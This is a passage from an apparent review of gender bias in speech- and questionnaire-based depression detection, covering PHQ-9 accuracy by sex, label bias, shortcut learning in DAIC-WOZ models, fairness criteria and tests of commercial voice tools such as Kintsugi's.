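A diagnostic interview supplies some of that outside information. Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019), in *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression*, obtained the original data from 58 studies in which people completed the PHQ-9 and had an interview within two weeks. They left out people from psychiatric settings and people recruited because of known symptoms, since screening is for cases nobody has recognised. Accuracy at the usual cut-off of 10 depended on the kind of interview:

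| Interview | Sensitivity | Specificity | Depressed women | Depressed men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semistructured: a trained clinician can ask follow-up questions | 88% | 85% | 573 of 3,906 | 351 of 2,812 |
| Fully structured: the interviewer reads from a script | 70% | 84% | 463 of 4,285 | 376 of 3,395 |
| MINI: a very short scripted interview | 77% | 87% | 337 of 1,666 | 212 of 1,286 |

Levis and colleagues compared accuracy by sex at every cut-off from 5 to 15 and found no sex difference that held up across all three kinds of interview. With 351 depressed men and 573 depressed women, there was an 80% probability of detecting a gap in sensitivity of about six percentage points, assuming sensitivity near 88% and ignoring variation between studies.

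An update with more than twice as many people did find a difference between men and women. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants. Specificity was 0 to 10 percentage points higher for men, depending on the interview and the cut-off, with a median of 3. A three-point difference means about 30 more false positives among 1,000 women who are not depressed than among 1,000 such men. One would expect a difference in this direction if women score extra points for poor sleep, tiredness and appetite.

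The cut-off determines how such differences affect the share of women and men labelled as depressed. *Norwegian reference data on the Fatigue Questionnaire and the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* reports that 9.8% of women and 5.9% of men scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Under a stricter rule that approximates a DSM diagnosis, the figure for men fell to 2.6%. A dataset with only one label per person doesn't show which rule was used.

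Some researchers want different cut-offs for men and women. Shi and colleagues cite a report that recommended counting women as depressed from 20 points and men from 14. Sensitivity was similar at those cut-offs (74.5% for women and 72.2% for men), but the lower cut-off for men wrongly flagged 36% of men without depression, while the cut-off for women wrongly flagged 26% of women without it. The PHQ-9 evidence does not support such a large adjustment. Levis and colleagues found that a cut-off of 10 gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity for both men and women.

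Interviews, however, also rely on what people say. A man who reports feeling fine both on the questionnaire and in the interview counts as a true negative even if he is depressed. The interviews also use the standard diagnostic criteria, which leave out heavy drinking and risk-taking. The pooled data are good evidence that the PHQ-9 detects depression in about the same share of men and women who meet those criteria and acknowledge their symptoms, but weak evidence about men who deny their symptoms.

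A study in Baltimore shows that an interviewer's freedom to probe can affect who is identified as depressed. *A comparison of self-report and clinical diagnostic interviews for depression* (2000) compared a scripted interview with one by clinicians. Even with a fairly generous definition of depression, the scripted interview identified only about 55% of the people the clinicians considered depressed. Many of those it missed had repeatedly failed to report symptoms that they put down to a life crisis or a medical condition. The scripted interview was more likely to miss men than women, and more likely to miss older people and those whose depression interfered less with their lives.

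In a study of patients about to start treatment, women were more likely than men to rate their depression as more severe than the clinician did. Women may have overstated their symptoms, men may have understated theirs, or clinicians may have taken women's complaints less seriously. Comparing the two ratings cannot separate these explanations, because both ratings are imperfect.

### Questionnaires designed to find depressed men

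Several questionnaires add the symptoms that the PHQ leaves out. They differ considerably in content, and none yet offers a clearly better label:

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Who took part in the tests | How a person without depression could score high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gotland Male Depression Scale | Stress, irritability, aggression, alcohol and drugs, plus conventional symptoms | Psychiatric patients, patients with physical illness, new fathers | Stress and drinking count alongside low mood |
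| MDRS-22 (Male Depression Risk Scale) | Anger, alcohol, drugs, risk-taking, suppressed emotion, bodily complaints | Mostly community volunteers | It has no items on low mood or loss of interest |
| GIDS-15 | Conventional symptoms, stress, anxiety, aggression, substance use | Online volunteers, problem drinkers, people with mild symptoms | Four of its five points need no conventional symptom |

The Gotland scale grew out of the Swedish programme that prompted the male depression hypothesis. In a doctoral thesis on developing a new scale for men, Rice (2011) wrote that every male-specific scale from the previous decade had significant measurement problems that compromised its validity. Those problems would carry over to any labels based on such a scale.

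Researchers developed the MDRS-22 in online samples, first of men only and then of both sexes. Jabłonka, Łądkowska and colleagues (2026) review the later studies in *Gender-Sensitive Depression Scales*. In one, MDRS-22 scores distinguished men in mental health treatment from men who were not, but PHQ-9 scores did not. In a German sample, though, the MDRS-22 was only about as good as the PHQ-9 at identifying men with distress, a diagnosed mental disorder or a history of treatment.

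The strongest argument for its questions comes from a seven-item version. Some Australian men had many externalising symptoms but scored below the PHQ-9 cut-off, and their suicide risk was still significantly elevated. A service that used only the PHQ-9 would have overlooked them. Their higher risk does not establish that they were depressed, since alcohol problems and impulsiveness also raise the risk of suicide. A developer might reasonably label these men positive when building a model to detect suicide risk, but would need a diagnosis before doing so for a depression detector.

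The GIDS-15 has 15 items in five groups, and a person gets at most one point per group, however many of its items they endorse. An angry, stressed man who drinks too much can therefore score 3 out of 5 without any conventional symptom of depression. None of the groups covers risk-taking, even though Cavanagh and colleagues found a larger gender difference in risk-taking than in any other symptom they reported in their meta-analysis.

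*Validation of a gender-specific binary depression screening version (GIDS-15)* tested the questionnaire on 1,173 people recruited online and 418 people in a programme for problem drinkers. The items on aggression were not very consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.53, where 1 is perfect), nor were those on substance use (0.51). False positives are hard to judge in the second sample because nearly everyone in it had a drinking problem, whether or not they were depressed.

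Pellowski and colleagues then tested the GIDS-15 on 203 people with mild depressive symptoms and, unlike in the earlier study, compared the scores with clinicians' ratings. Only a fifth of the participants were men. The trial excluded anyone with major depression, so it cannot show what share of men with major depression the GIDS-15 would detect.

Jabłonka and colleagues conclude that these questionnaires may be useful alongside standard ones, but that clinical studies still need to confirm their diagnostic accuracy. Adding a questionnaire nearly always identifies more depressed people, but whether it is worth adding also depends on how many healthy people it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men are depressed, and the PHQ catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 135 of the other 900. A second questionnaire catches 20 of the 40 missed men and flags 10% of the healthy men the PHQ had not flagged. Sensitivity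 rises from 60% to 80%, false positives rise from 135 to about 212, and the share of flagged men who are depressed falls from 31% to 27%. That might be acceptable for a service that interviews everyone it flags. If the results were used as training labels, the extra false positives would teach a model to associate ordinary anger and drinking with depression.

### When the label is a doctor's diagnosis

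Some datasets use a diagnosis from medical records instead of a questionnaire. This can add a clinician's judgement to the label, but only for people who went to see one. Berger, Addis and colleagues (2013), in *Men's reactions to mental health labels, forms of help-seeking*, found that men who held more strongly to masculine norms were less willing to seek professional help. The men also responded better to a suggestion of treatment from a psychotherapist than from a doctor or their partner.

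Gender differences in help-seeking can have a large effect on labels, even if doctors recognise depression equally often in the women and men they see. Suppose 60% of depressed women and 40% of depressed men seek help, and doctors recognise depression in half of those who do. The records will then contain a diagnosis for 30% of depressed women and 20% of depressed men. If a developer labels everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, 70% of depressed women and 80% of depressed men will be mislabelled.

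Doctors may also recognise depression less often in men who do seek help. Shi and colleagues argue that men mask their symptoms and that health professionals under-diagnose them as a result, but their paper does not test this hypothesis. The Gotland programme offers suggestive evidence, but it measured suicides rather than how often doctors recognised depression in male and female patients with the same symptoms. The evidence that clinicians recognise depression less often in men is therefore weaker than the evidence that men seek help less often.

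Clinicians sometimes find depression that a questionnaire misses. Jabłonka and colleagues describe a study of elderly psychiatric patients with major depression in which the Beck inventory missed between a quarter and a half of the men, depending on the cut-off. These men had already reached a psychiatrist, so the study doesn't measure how many others never did.

### How biased labels can hide a biased model

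Label bias is hard to detect because developers usually test a model against the same kind of labels they used to train it. Suppose a questionnaire catches 85% of depressed women but only 60% of depressed men. A model trained on its labels flags 80% of the people whom the questionnaire labelled depressed, and 20% of everyone else:

| | 100 depressed women | 100 depressed men |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled depressed | 85 | 60 |
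| Labelled depressed and flagged by the model (80%) | 68 | 48 |
| Labelled healthy by mistake | 15 | 40 |
| Labelled healthy by mistake but flagged by the model (20%) | 3 | 8 |
| **Total flagged** | **71** | **56** |
| Sensitivity according to an audit against the labels | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 71% | 56% |

The audit reports perfect equality, because it never counts the 15 women and 40 men with the wrong label as depressed. In general:

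true sensitivity = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Let q be the share of depressed people the questionnaire identifies, s the share of labelled cases the model flags, and f the share of unlabelled people it flags. The gap between women and men in the share of depressed people flagged by the model is the difference in q (0.25) multiplied by s − f (0.60), or 15 percentage points.

A model that reproduces the labels more faithfully has a wider gap in sensitivity between women and men. If it flagged 95% of labelled cases and 5% of everyone else, its true sensitivity would be about 82% for women and 59% for men. Both figures are higher than before, but the figure for women rises far more. A model that matched the questionnaire perfectly would have the same 25-point gap as the questionnaire.

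The example may be too pessimistic in assuming that the model treats mislabelled depressed people exactly like healthy people. A man can deny feeling low and still speak slowly and quietly, and a model that has learned to recognise such speech might flag him anyway. If it flagged half of the mislabelled people in each group, true sensitivity would be about 76% for women and 68% for men. An audit against the labels would count these correct flags as false positives, with more of them among men than among women.

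The 60% figure for men is also an assumption. The study of elderly patients makes it conceivable, but the pooled PHQ-9 data show nothing close to a 25-point gap when the questionnaire is checked against a diagnostic interview. For the gap to be that large, the interview would also have to miss many depressed men.

There is better evidence for the opposite error, where the questionnaire labels healthy women as depressed. If its specificity is three percentage points lower for women, as in the median result from Negeri and colleagues, the same model would wrongly flag about 1.8 percentage points more healthy women than healthy men (0.03 × 0.60). An audit that checks the model against the questionnaire labels would miss this error too.

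## How data, features and cut-offs produce unequal errors

Even with perfect labels, a model can miss more depressed men than depressed women, or flag more healthy women than healthy men. One cause is the make-up of the training data, from which a model can learn to treat gender as evidence of depression. Another is applying the same cut-off to everyone.

### Gender as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that goes with the label in the training data although it is no sign of the illness. Gender can be one in DAIC-WOZ. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, counted the depressed and healthy participants of each gender in the training and development portions. The organisers of a competition had withheld the figures for the test portion, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual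 Inference*, supply:

| Portion | Women with a depression label | Men with a depression label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 of 44 (39%) | 14 of 63 (22%) |
| Development | 7 of 19 (37%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Test | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |

In the training set, women's odds of being labelled depressed are 2.2 times men's. A model can therefore make fewer training errors by predicting depression from weaker vocal evidence for women than for men.

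A common training step makes gender even more useful for predicting the depression label. Because most participants are healthy, developers often discard healthy people's recordings at random until the two labels are equally common. That would leave about 11 healthy women and 20 healthy men, alongside 17 depressed women and 14 depressed men. A model that flagged every woman and no men as depressed would correctly classify about 37 of these 62 people (60%) without using any information about depression.

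A network can detect most speakers' gender from the sound of their voices, even if the data has no field for gender. This is because pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract differ far more between men and women than between depressed and healthy people.

Bailey and Plumbley tested whether this happens. They rebuilt DepAudioNet, a neural network from 2016 whose input is a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 40 frequency bands over time. They suspected that this format emphasises pitch and vocal tract information, so they also built versions that take the raw sound wave and learn their own filters. They trained each version once with equal numbers of depressed and healthy people, and once with 14 people from each combination of gender and label. These are the F1 scores on the development portion before and after the gender balancing:

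| Input | Learning rate falls every | Depressed women | Depressed men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel-spectrogram | 2 rounds | 0.62 → 0.40 | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.627 → 0.539 |
| Mel-spectrogram | 3 rounds | 0.64 → 0.45 | 0.28 → 0.32 | 0.634 → 0.549 |
| Raw audio, one filter layer | 2 rounds | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.42 → 0.50 | 0.604 → 0.609 |
| Raw audio, one filter layer | 3 rounds | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.619 → 0.641 |
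| Raw audio, two filter layers | 2 rounds | 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.39 → 0.51 | 0.648 → 0.617 |
| Raw audio, two filter layers | 3 rounds | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.27 → 0.60 | 0.658 → 0.630 |

The overall score, which averages F1 for the depressed and healthy classes, fell by 14% in the first row. Bailey and Plumbley concluded that the gender imbalance had inflated the original result and that raw audio may be more robust.

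The scores in the first row imply that, before balancing, the model flagged roughly 12 of the 19 women and 2 of the 16 men. It correctly flagged about six of the seven depressed women but only one of the five depressed men. After balancing, it flagged about six women and four men. This pattern would be expected if the first model had relied partly on gender.

The fall in the overall score is harder to explain by gender. After balancing, the model also became worse at telling depressed women from healthy women, a task in which gender cues cannot help. It flagged about 81% of depressed women and 49% of healthy women before balancing, and about 36% and 27% afterwards. Also, because depression rates in the development portion are fairly similar for men and women, flagging every woman and no man would score only 0.51 there, compared with 0.49 expected from coin flips. Chance probably explains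 part of the drop, since the development portion has only 35 people.

The case for raw audio is also modest. The sound wave contains everything that goes into a mel-spectrogram, including pitch, so a network can learn gender from either. Before balancing, the raw-audio models with two filter layers scored much worse on depressed men than on depressed women. Bailey and Plumbley note that they tested only one dataset and one architecture.

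Hu and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because men and women in their test data have nearly equal depression rates. They trained two other networks on the combined training and development portions, where 38% of women and 24% of men have a depression label. Both networks received gender as an input alongside the voice. Hu and colleagues print summary scores, which these counts reproduce exactly:

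| | First network: women | First network: men | Second network: women | Second network: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed people flagged | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Healthy people flagged | 6 of 17 | 2 of 16 | 4 of 17 | 1 of 16 |
| Share of everyone flagged | 46% | 17% | 42% | 22% |

The first network flagged women as depressed 2.6 times as often as men, although the women were no more likely to be depressed. Both networks missed more depressed men than depressed women and wrongly flagged more healthy women than healthy men, as would happen if they used gender as a shortcut for detecting depression. A network given only the voice might rely on gender less.

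### Other shortcuts in the same recordings

Models can exploit features of these interviews that have no obvious connection with gender. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, found that models given the interviewer's questions concentrate on the part of the conversation where she asks about past mental health problems. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found a similar problem in E-DAIC and in a third collection, ANDROIDS. Models trained only on the interviewer's side of the conversation often scored well.

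Such a shortcut could still affect men and women differently. If depressed men are less likely to have a past diagnosis, or to mention one, a model that depends on this part of the interview will miss more of them.

A model can also label a segment of speech by recognising the speaker and repeating the label it learned for that person. This can happen when researchers cut each interview into short segments, as they often do, and put segments from the same person in both the training and the test data. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect using 714 test segments from 38 people in DAIC-WOZ. They built two training sets of equal size, only one of which included other segments from those 38 people. One network classified 97.65% of the test segments correctly when trained on the set that included them, and 58.74% when trained on the other.

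About 70% of DAIC-WOZ participants are not depressed, so a model that labelled everyone "not depressed" would be right about 70% of the time, and an accuracy of 58.74% is poor. Testing a model on speakers it was trained on can also hide a gender gap, because a model that is right about nearly everyone has almost no gap to measure. The gap may appear when the model is used on new patients.

The evidence that models exploit background noise is weaker. *All I Hear is Noise* compared a classifier's results on full E-DAIC recordings with those on only the stretches without speech. With two of three feature sets, the classifier did about as well without speech as on the full recordings (F1 of 0.67 against 0.66, and 0.74 for both). With the third, it did worse without speech (0.66 against 0.75). Each score is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, weighted by class size. Labelling all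 275 participants healthy would score 0.66 on this measure, so some of the similarity may arise because the classifier learned little from either kind of recording.

### One cut-off for two distributions

A model that uses no shortcuts can still make unequal errors if its scores separate depressed from healthy people less well in one group. Suppose a model's scores for healthy men and healthy women both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Depressed women average 1.5 and depressed men 1.0, with the same spread. The model flags everyone who scores above 0.75.

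Sensitivity is then Φ(1.5 − 0.75) = Φ(0.75), or 77%, for women and Φ(1.0 − 0.75) = Φ(0.25), or 60%, for men. The false positive rate, the share of healthy people whom the model flags, is 1 − Φ(0.75), or 23%, for both. If 10% of women and 5% of men are depressed, the results per 1,000 people are:

| | Women, cut-off 0.75 | Men, cut-off 0.75 | Men, cut-off 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 100 | 50 | 50 |
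| Depressed and flagged | 77 | 30 | 39 |
| Healthy but flagged | 204 | 215 | 381 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 60% | 77% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 12% | 9% |

Lowering the men's cut-off to 0.25 makes sensitivity equal for men and women. The model then detects about nine more depressed men but wrongly flags 166 more healthy ones, or 19 false alarms per extra case. Raising the women's cut-off to 1.25 would also make sensitivity equal, but it would miss 17 more depressed women and detect no additional depressed men.

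Separate cut-offs work much better if all the men's scores are lower by the same amount. Suppose healthy men average −0.5 and depressed men 1.0, so the two groups are as far apart as they are among women. A cut-off of 0.75 would again catch only 60% of depressed men, but lowering it to 0.25 would give men the same sensitivity (77%) and false positive rate (23%) as women.

The area under the ROC curve distinguishes these two cases. In the first example it is 0.86 for women and 0.76 for men, and in the second it is 0.86 for both. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) reports the second pattern in a chest X-ray model. The model's area under the curve did not differ significantly between racial groups, but its specificity for healthy X-rays did differ at a shared cut-off. Separate cut-offs for each group could largely fix that kind of gap.

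Researchers do not yet know which case is more common for depression. A shift in everyone's scores could come from ordinary differences between men's and women's voices, and unequal separation could come from an interaction between gender and depression. Cameron and colleagues found no such interaction in the US interviews, but their models detected depression poorly.

### Too few depressed men

The development portion of DAIC-WOZ contains five depressed men, so correctly flagging one more or one fewer of them changes male sensitivity by 20 percentage points. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the precision of a comparison between sensitivities depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, so adding healthy participants does not improve it.

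A confidence interval shows how little five people can reveal. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If a model catches a share s of n depressed people, the 95% interval is

[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

A model that catches three of five depressed men has an estimated sensitivity of 60%, with a 95% interval from 23% to 88%. Bailey and Plumbley's first model caught one of five depressed men and six of seven depressed women, but even this large gap is uncertain, because the intervals are 4% to 62% for men and 49% to 97% for women. In the first network that Hu and colleagues tested, sensitivity was 43 percentage points higher for women, but the interval for that gap runs from 7 points higher for men to 72 points higher for women.

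Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an audit needs. With equal numbers of depressed women and men, an 80% chance of detecting a gap and the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] ÷ (s₁ − s₂)²,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sensitivities. The gap between 77% and 60% in the cut-off example would require about 107 depressed women and 107 depressed men. At base rates of 10% and 5%, that means recruiting some 1,070 women and 2,140 men. All three portions of DAIC-WOZ together contain 31 depressed women and 26 depressed men.

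An audit of such a small group may find no significant gap even when a large one exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating these cases as unresolved and reporting the raw gap, its confidence interval and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. Auditors should then look for evidence in how the system works, including its features and the path from gender to the outcome. That evidence is fairly strong for models trained on DAIC-WOZ, because the training labels differ by gender, speakers' voices reveal their gender, and balancing the data changed whom Bailey and Plumbley's models flagged.

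### When F1 creates a gap

F1 can differ between men and women even when a model is equally sensitive and specific for both, because it also depends on the base rate. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives a formula equivalent to

F1 = 2s ÷ [1 + s + f(1 − p)/p],

where s is sensitivity, f the false positive rate and p the base rate. If s and f stay the same, F1 rises with the base rate.

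In *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a speech network on E-DAIC that detected depression with an F1 of 0.62 in women and 0.22 in men. Most of this gap reflects the make-up of the test set, in which 74% of the women's segments had a depression label, compared with 19% of the men's. Flipping a coin for each segment would give an expected F1 of about 0.60 for women and 0.27 for men, so the network did slightly better than chance for women and slightly worse for men.

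Base rates explain little of the gap that Bailey and Plumbley found. Guessing by coin flip on their development data would score about 0.42 for depressed women and 0.38 for depressed men, whereas the first model scored 0.62 and 0.28.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that the area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, can favour groups with higher base rates. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem, so they are better for comparing men and women.

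### Four definitions of fairness

Fairness researchers have several criteria for what should be equal between groups. Cheong, Kuzucu and colleagues, in *Towards Gender Fairness for Mental Health Prediction*, use four, expressing each as a ratio between the groups and accepting anything from 0.80 to 1.20. The first network that Hu and colleagues tested illustrates all four:

| Criterion | What must be equal | Women | Men | Ratio |
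|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share flagged | 46% | 17% | 2.6 |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | 71% | 29% | 2.5 |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | 71% and 35% | 29% and 13% | 2.5 and 2.8 |
| Equal accuracy | Share classified correctly | 67% | 70% | 0.96 |

The network passes the test of equal accuracy but fails the other three. It misclassified eight of 24 women and seven of 23 men. Six of the eight errors for women were false alarms, while five of the seven for men were missed cases. Equal accuracy is therefore a poor criterion for screening, because a missed illness and an unnecessary interview count equally towards accuracy.

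A model can also satisfy equal opportunity and still make unequal errors on healthy people. In *U-Fair* (Cheong, Bangar and colleagues, 2025), one model tested on E-DAIC had a ratio of 1.00 for equal opportunity, but 1.67 for statistical parity and 5.00 for equalised odds. Since sensitivity was equal, the equalised odds ratio presumably reflects a much higher false positive rate among women.

Statistical parity is the only one of the four that does not use the labels, so errors in the labels can't distort the comparison. But if depression really is more common in women, a perfect test would violate parity.

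### Why the criteria conflict

No model can satisfy every reasonable fairness criterion when base rates differ between groups. Chouldechova (2017) derived the reason in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, during a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

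The proof takes a few lines of algebra. In a group of N people with base rate p, let FNR be the false negative rate (1 − sensitivity), FPR the false positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value. The numbers of true and false positives are

TP = pN(1 − FNR) and FP = (1 − p)N × FPR.

By definition, PPV = TP/(TP + FP), which rearranges to

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Substituting the first two expressions and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

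FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If a test has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) for women and men, its false positive rate in each group is proportional to the odds of depression, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. At base rates of 10% for women and 5% for men, the odds are 0.111 and 0.053, so the false positive rate must be 2.1 times as high for women. When base rates differ, all three measures can be equal only if the test produces no false positives or detects nobody with depression.

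In the cut-off example, the choice of criterion makes an enormous practical difference. Keep the women's cut-off at 0.75, and move the men's until they match the women on one measure:

| Measure to match | Men's cut-off | Men's sensitivity | Healthy men flagged per 1,000 men | Men's PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.25 | 77% | 381 | 9% |
| Share flagged | 0.64 | 64% | 248 | 11% |
| False positive rate | 0.75 | 60% | 215 | 12% |
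| Accuracy | 0.78 | 59% | 206 | 12% |
| Positive predictive value | 2.04 | 15% | 20 | 27% |

The model separates depressed from healthy people less well among men than among women, so no cut-off for men matches both the sensitivity and the false positive rate for women. Making both rates equal, known as equalised odds, would mean making the model's results for women worse.

### Which error matters most in screening

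Roy and colleagues argue that whether missed cases or false alarms matter more depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. Patients flagged as at high risk of returning to hospital get extra support, so the researchers give priority to avoiding missed cases. Flagging a patient as at high risk of dying could prompt premature conversations about limiting treatment, which makes a false alarm much more harmful.

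Depression screening resembles the first case if a flag leads only to a confidential interview with a clinician. The interview can correct a false alarm in about an hour, while a person the system misses may go untreated for months or years. This is the main argument for equal opportunity, and it is especially strong for men if they are less likely to seek help on their own.

False alarms matter more when a flag has other consequences. An employer or insurer might see it, or a busy doctor might prescribe medication without a proper assessment. Too many false alarms can also lead clinicians to ignore the system. The first network that Hu and colleagues tested flagged 35% of healthy women and 13% of healthy men, so healthy women would bear most of this burden. However, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

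Clinicians have a reason to prefer equal positive predictive value, because flagged men and flagged women would then be equally likely to be depressed. If they learn that 27% of flagged women but only 12% of flagged men are depressed, they may take men's flags less seriously. But equalizing the values by raising the men's cut-off to 2.04 would leave 85% of depressed men unflagged, which defeats the purpose of screening them.

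A more serious objection to equal opportunity is that it can reduce the number of depressed people found when interview time is limited. In the cut-off example, lowering the women's cut-off slightly from 0.75 would add nine false alarms for each extra depressed woman found. For men, the number is 19 × e^(0.5 − c) at a cut-off of c, or about 24 at the cut-off of 0.25 that makes sensitivity equal. To find as many depressed people as possible with a fixed number of interviews, a service would therefore raise the men's cut-off to about 1.25, which would catch only 40% of depressed men.

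Choosing equal sensitivity here amounts to treating finding one more depressed man as about 2.7 times as valuable as finding one more depressed woman. One could defend giving men some extra weight, since screening may be the only way to reach those who avoid doctors. Justifying a factor of 2.7 would require evidence that these men benefit about 2.7 times as much as women from being found.

When a flag leads only to an interview, reducing missed cases should take priority over reducing false alarms, so developers should report sensitivity separately for men and women at a number of false alarms the service can handle. If the model scores men lower overall but still separates depressed from healthy men well, a separate cut-off for men is a simple remedy. If it separates them poorly, developers would do better to collect recordings of more depressed men and look for features that detect their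 depression.

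## Tests of voice, video and phone-based systems

The DAIC recordings include too few depressed men to measure a gap in sensitivity between the sexes precisely. Companies that develop voice screening have recorded far more people. One of them, the Californian start-up Kintsugi, published enough figures to show whether its tool is poor at telling depressed men from healthy men or just uses the wrong cut-off for them.

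### Kintsugi's voice tool

Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media for *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, then used their own devices to record at least 25 seconds of speech answering the question "How was your day?" The researchers trained a neural network on data from 10,442 participants to predict a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, and tested it on the other 4,456. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi.

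The tool has two cut-offs. Above the higher one it reports signs of depression, and below the lower one it reports none. In between, it recommends further evaluation. That happened to about a fifth of the test group, and the accuracy figures leave these people out:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 74.0% (71.4 to 76.5) | 59.3% (54.0 to 64.4) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 68.9% (66.2 to 71.4) | 83.9% (80.8 to 86.7) |
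| Share who scored 10 or more | 48% | 37% |
| Share flagged | 52% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 68% |

The last three rows follow from the published accuracy figures and the errors by gender in the study's supplement, *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025). These figures imply that the test included about 360 depressed men and 1,180 depressed women. With samples of that size, chance does not explain the 15-point gap in sensitivity, which has a 95% interval of about 9 to 20 points.

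The tool distinguishes depressed from healthy people about as well in men as in women. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the depressed and healthy averages is z(sensitivity) + z(specificity), where z converts a share into standard deviations. This gives 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.14 for women and 0.24 + 0.99 = 1.23 for men. The corresponding areas under the ROC curve are 0.79 and 0.81. Leaving out the uncertain cases probably inflates both results, but the tool returned no answer for similar shares of men and women (20% and 21%), so the comparison between them should still be valid.

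The gap therefore comes mainly from using the same cut-offs for both sexes when men score lower. On the same assumptions, a lower cut-off for men could raise their sensitivity to 74% and reduce their specificity to about 72%, still slightly above the women's. Among 1,000 men, 100 of them depressed, the tool would find about 15 more of the depressed men and wrongly flag about 107 more of the others.

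Mazur and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low sensitivity in men. Only 27% of the training group were men, even though the team ran extra advertisements with pictures of men. The network may also have learned to associate a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression. The second reason fits the results better, because training on too few men should have made the network worse at separating depressed from healthy men. The network could also detect gender easily, because its inputs included speaker embeddings, which are numbers designed to tell one voice from another.

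Even an accurate model would give men lower scores in both groups if the depressed men had milder symptoms than the depressed women and the healthy men had fewer symptoms than the healthy women. Comparing men and women with the same PHQ-9 total would help to distinguish this explanation from bias.

As in the conflict Chouldechova described, a flag is about equally reliable for both genders, but the error rates differ. A clinician who saw only flagged patients would not notice this difference.

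It is uncertain how well these figures would apply in a doctor's surgery. About 45% of the volunteers scored above the threshold for depression, far more than in the general population, and the test group came from the same recruitment drive as the training group. Annals of Family Medicine's *Annals Journal Club* (2025), a set of discussion questions on the study, covers how the volunteers were recruited, how the researchers handled the uncertain results, and spectrum bias, in which a test's accuracy changes with the mix of mild and severe cases. Any of these factors could change the size of the gender gap.

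### Two other commercial voice models

The London company thymia tested a model that listens to people reading aloud and describing their recent mood. Norbury, Fairs and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, used recordings from 30,135 paid volunteers. The labels came from what participants reported about their symptoms and past diagnoses. Unusually, the company recorded both birth sex and gender identity:

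| Depression results | Number tested | Area under the ROC curve | Combined difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female at birth | 974 | 0.838 | 0.111 |
| Male at birth | 515 | 0.828 | |
| Women and nonbinary people | 975 | 0.834 | 0.067 |
| Men | 514 | 0.842 | |

Whether the model did very slightly better for men or for women depended on how the researchers grouped people. The two groupings must overlap heavily, so these differences are probably noise. The areas under the curve within each group are also about as high as the overall figure of 0.842. A model that relied heavily on gender would do noticeably worse when men and women were assessed separately.

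The Kintsugi results show that equal separation does not guarantee equal sensitivity. The last column combines differences in sensitivity and specificity, with 0 meaning no difference. For depression, Norbury and colleagues do not say which group the errors favoured. The published likelihood ratios imply a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 87% across all participants. For anxiety, the difference by birth sex was much larger, at 0.251, and the model caught a larger share of anxious females than of anxious males. The researchers suggest that this may be because anxiety was more common among the women in the training data.

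Ellipsis Health, in San Francisco, tested its model on 2,007 recorded calls between members of a US health insurance plan and their case managers (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*). The calls took place for other reasons, but the case managers had asked the PHQ-9 questions during them. Staff removed that part of each recording, and the model estimated the PHQ-8 score from the words and the sound of the voice in the rest.

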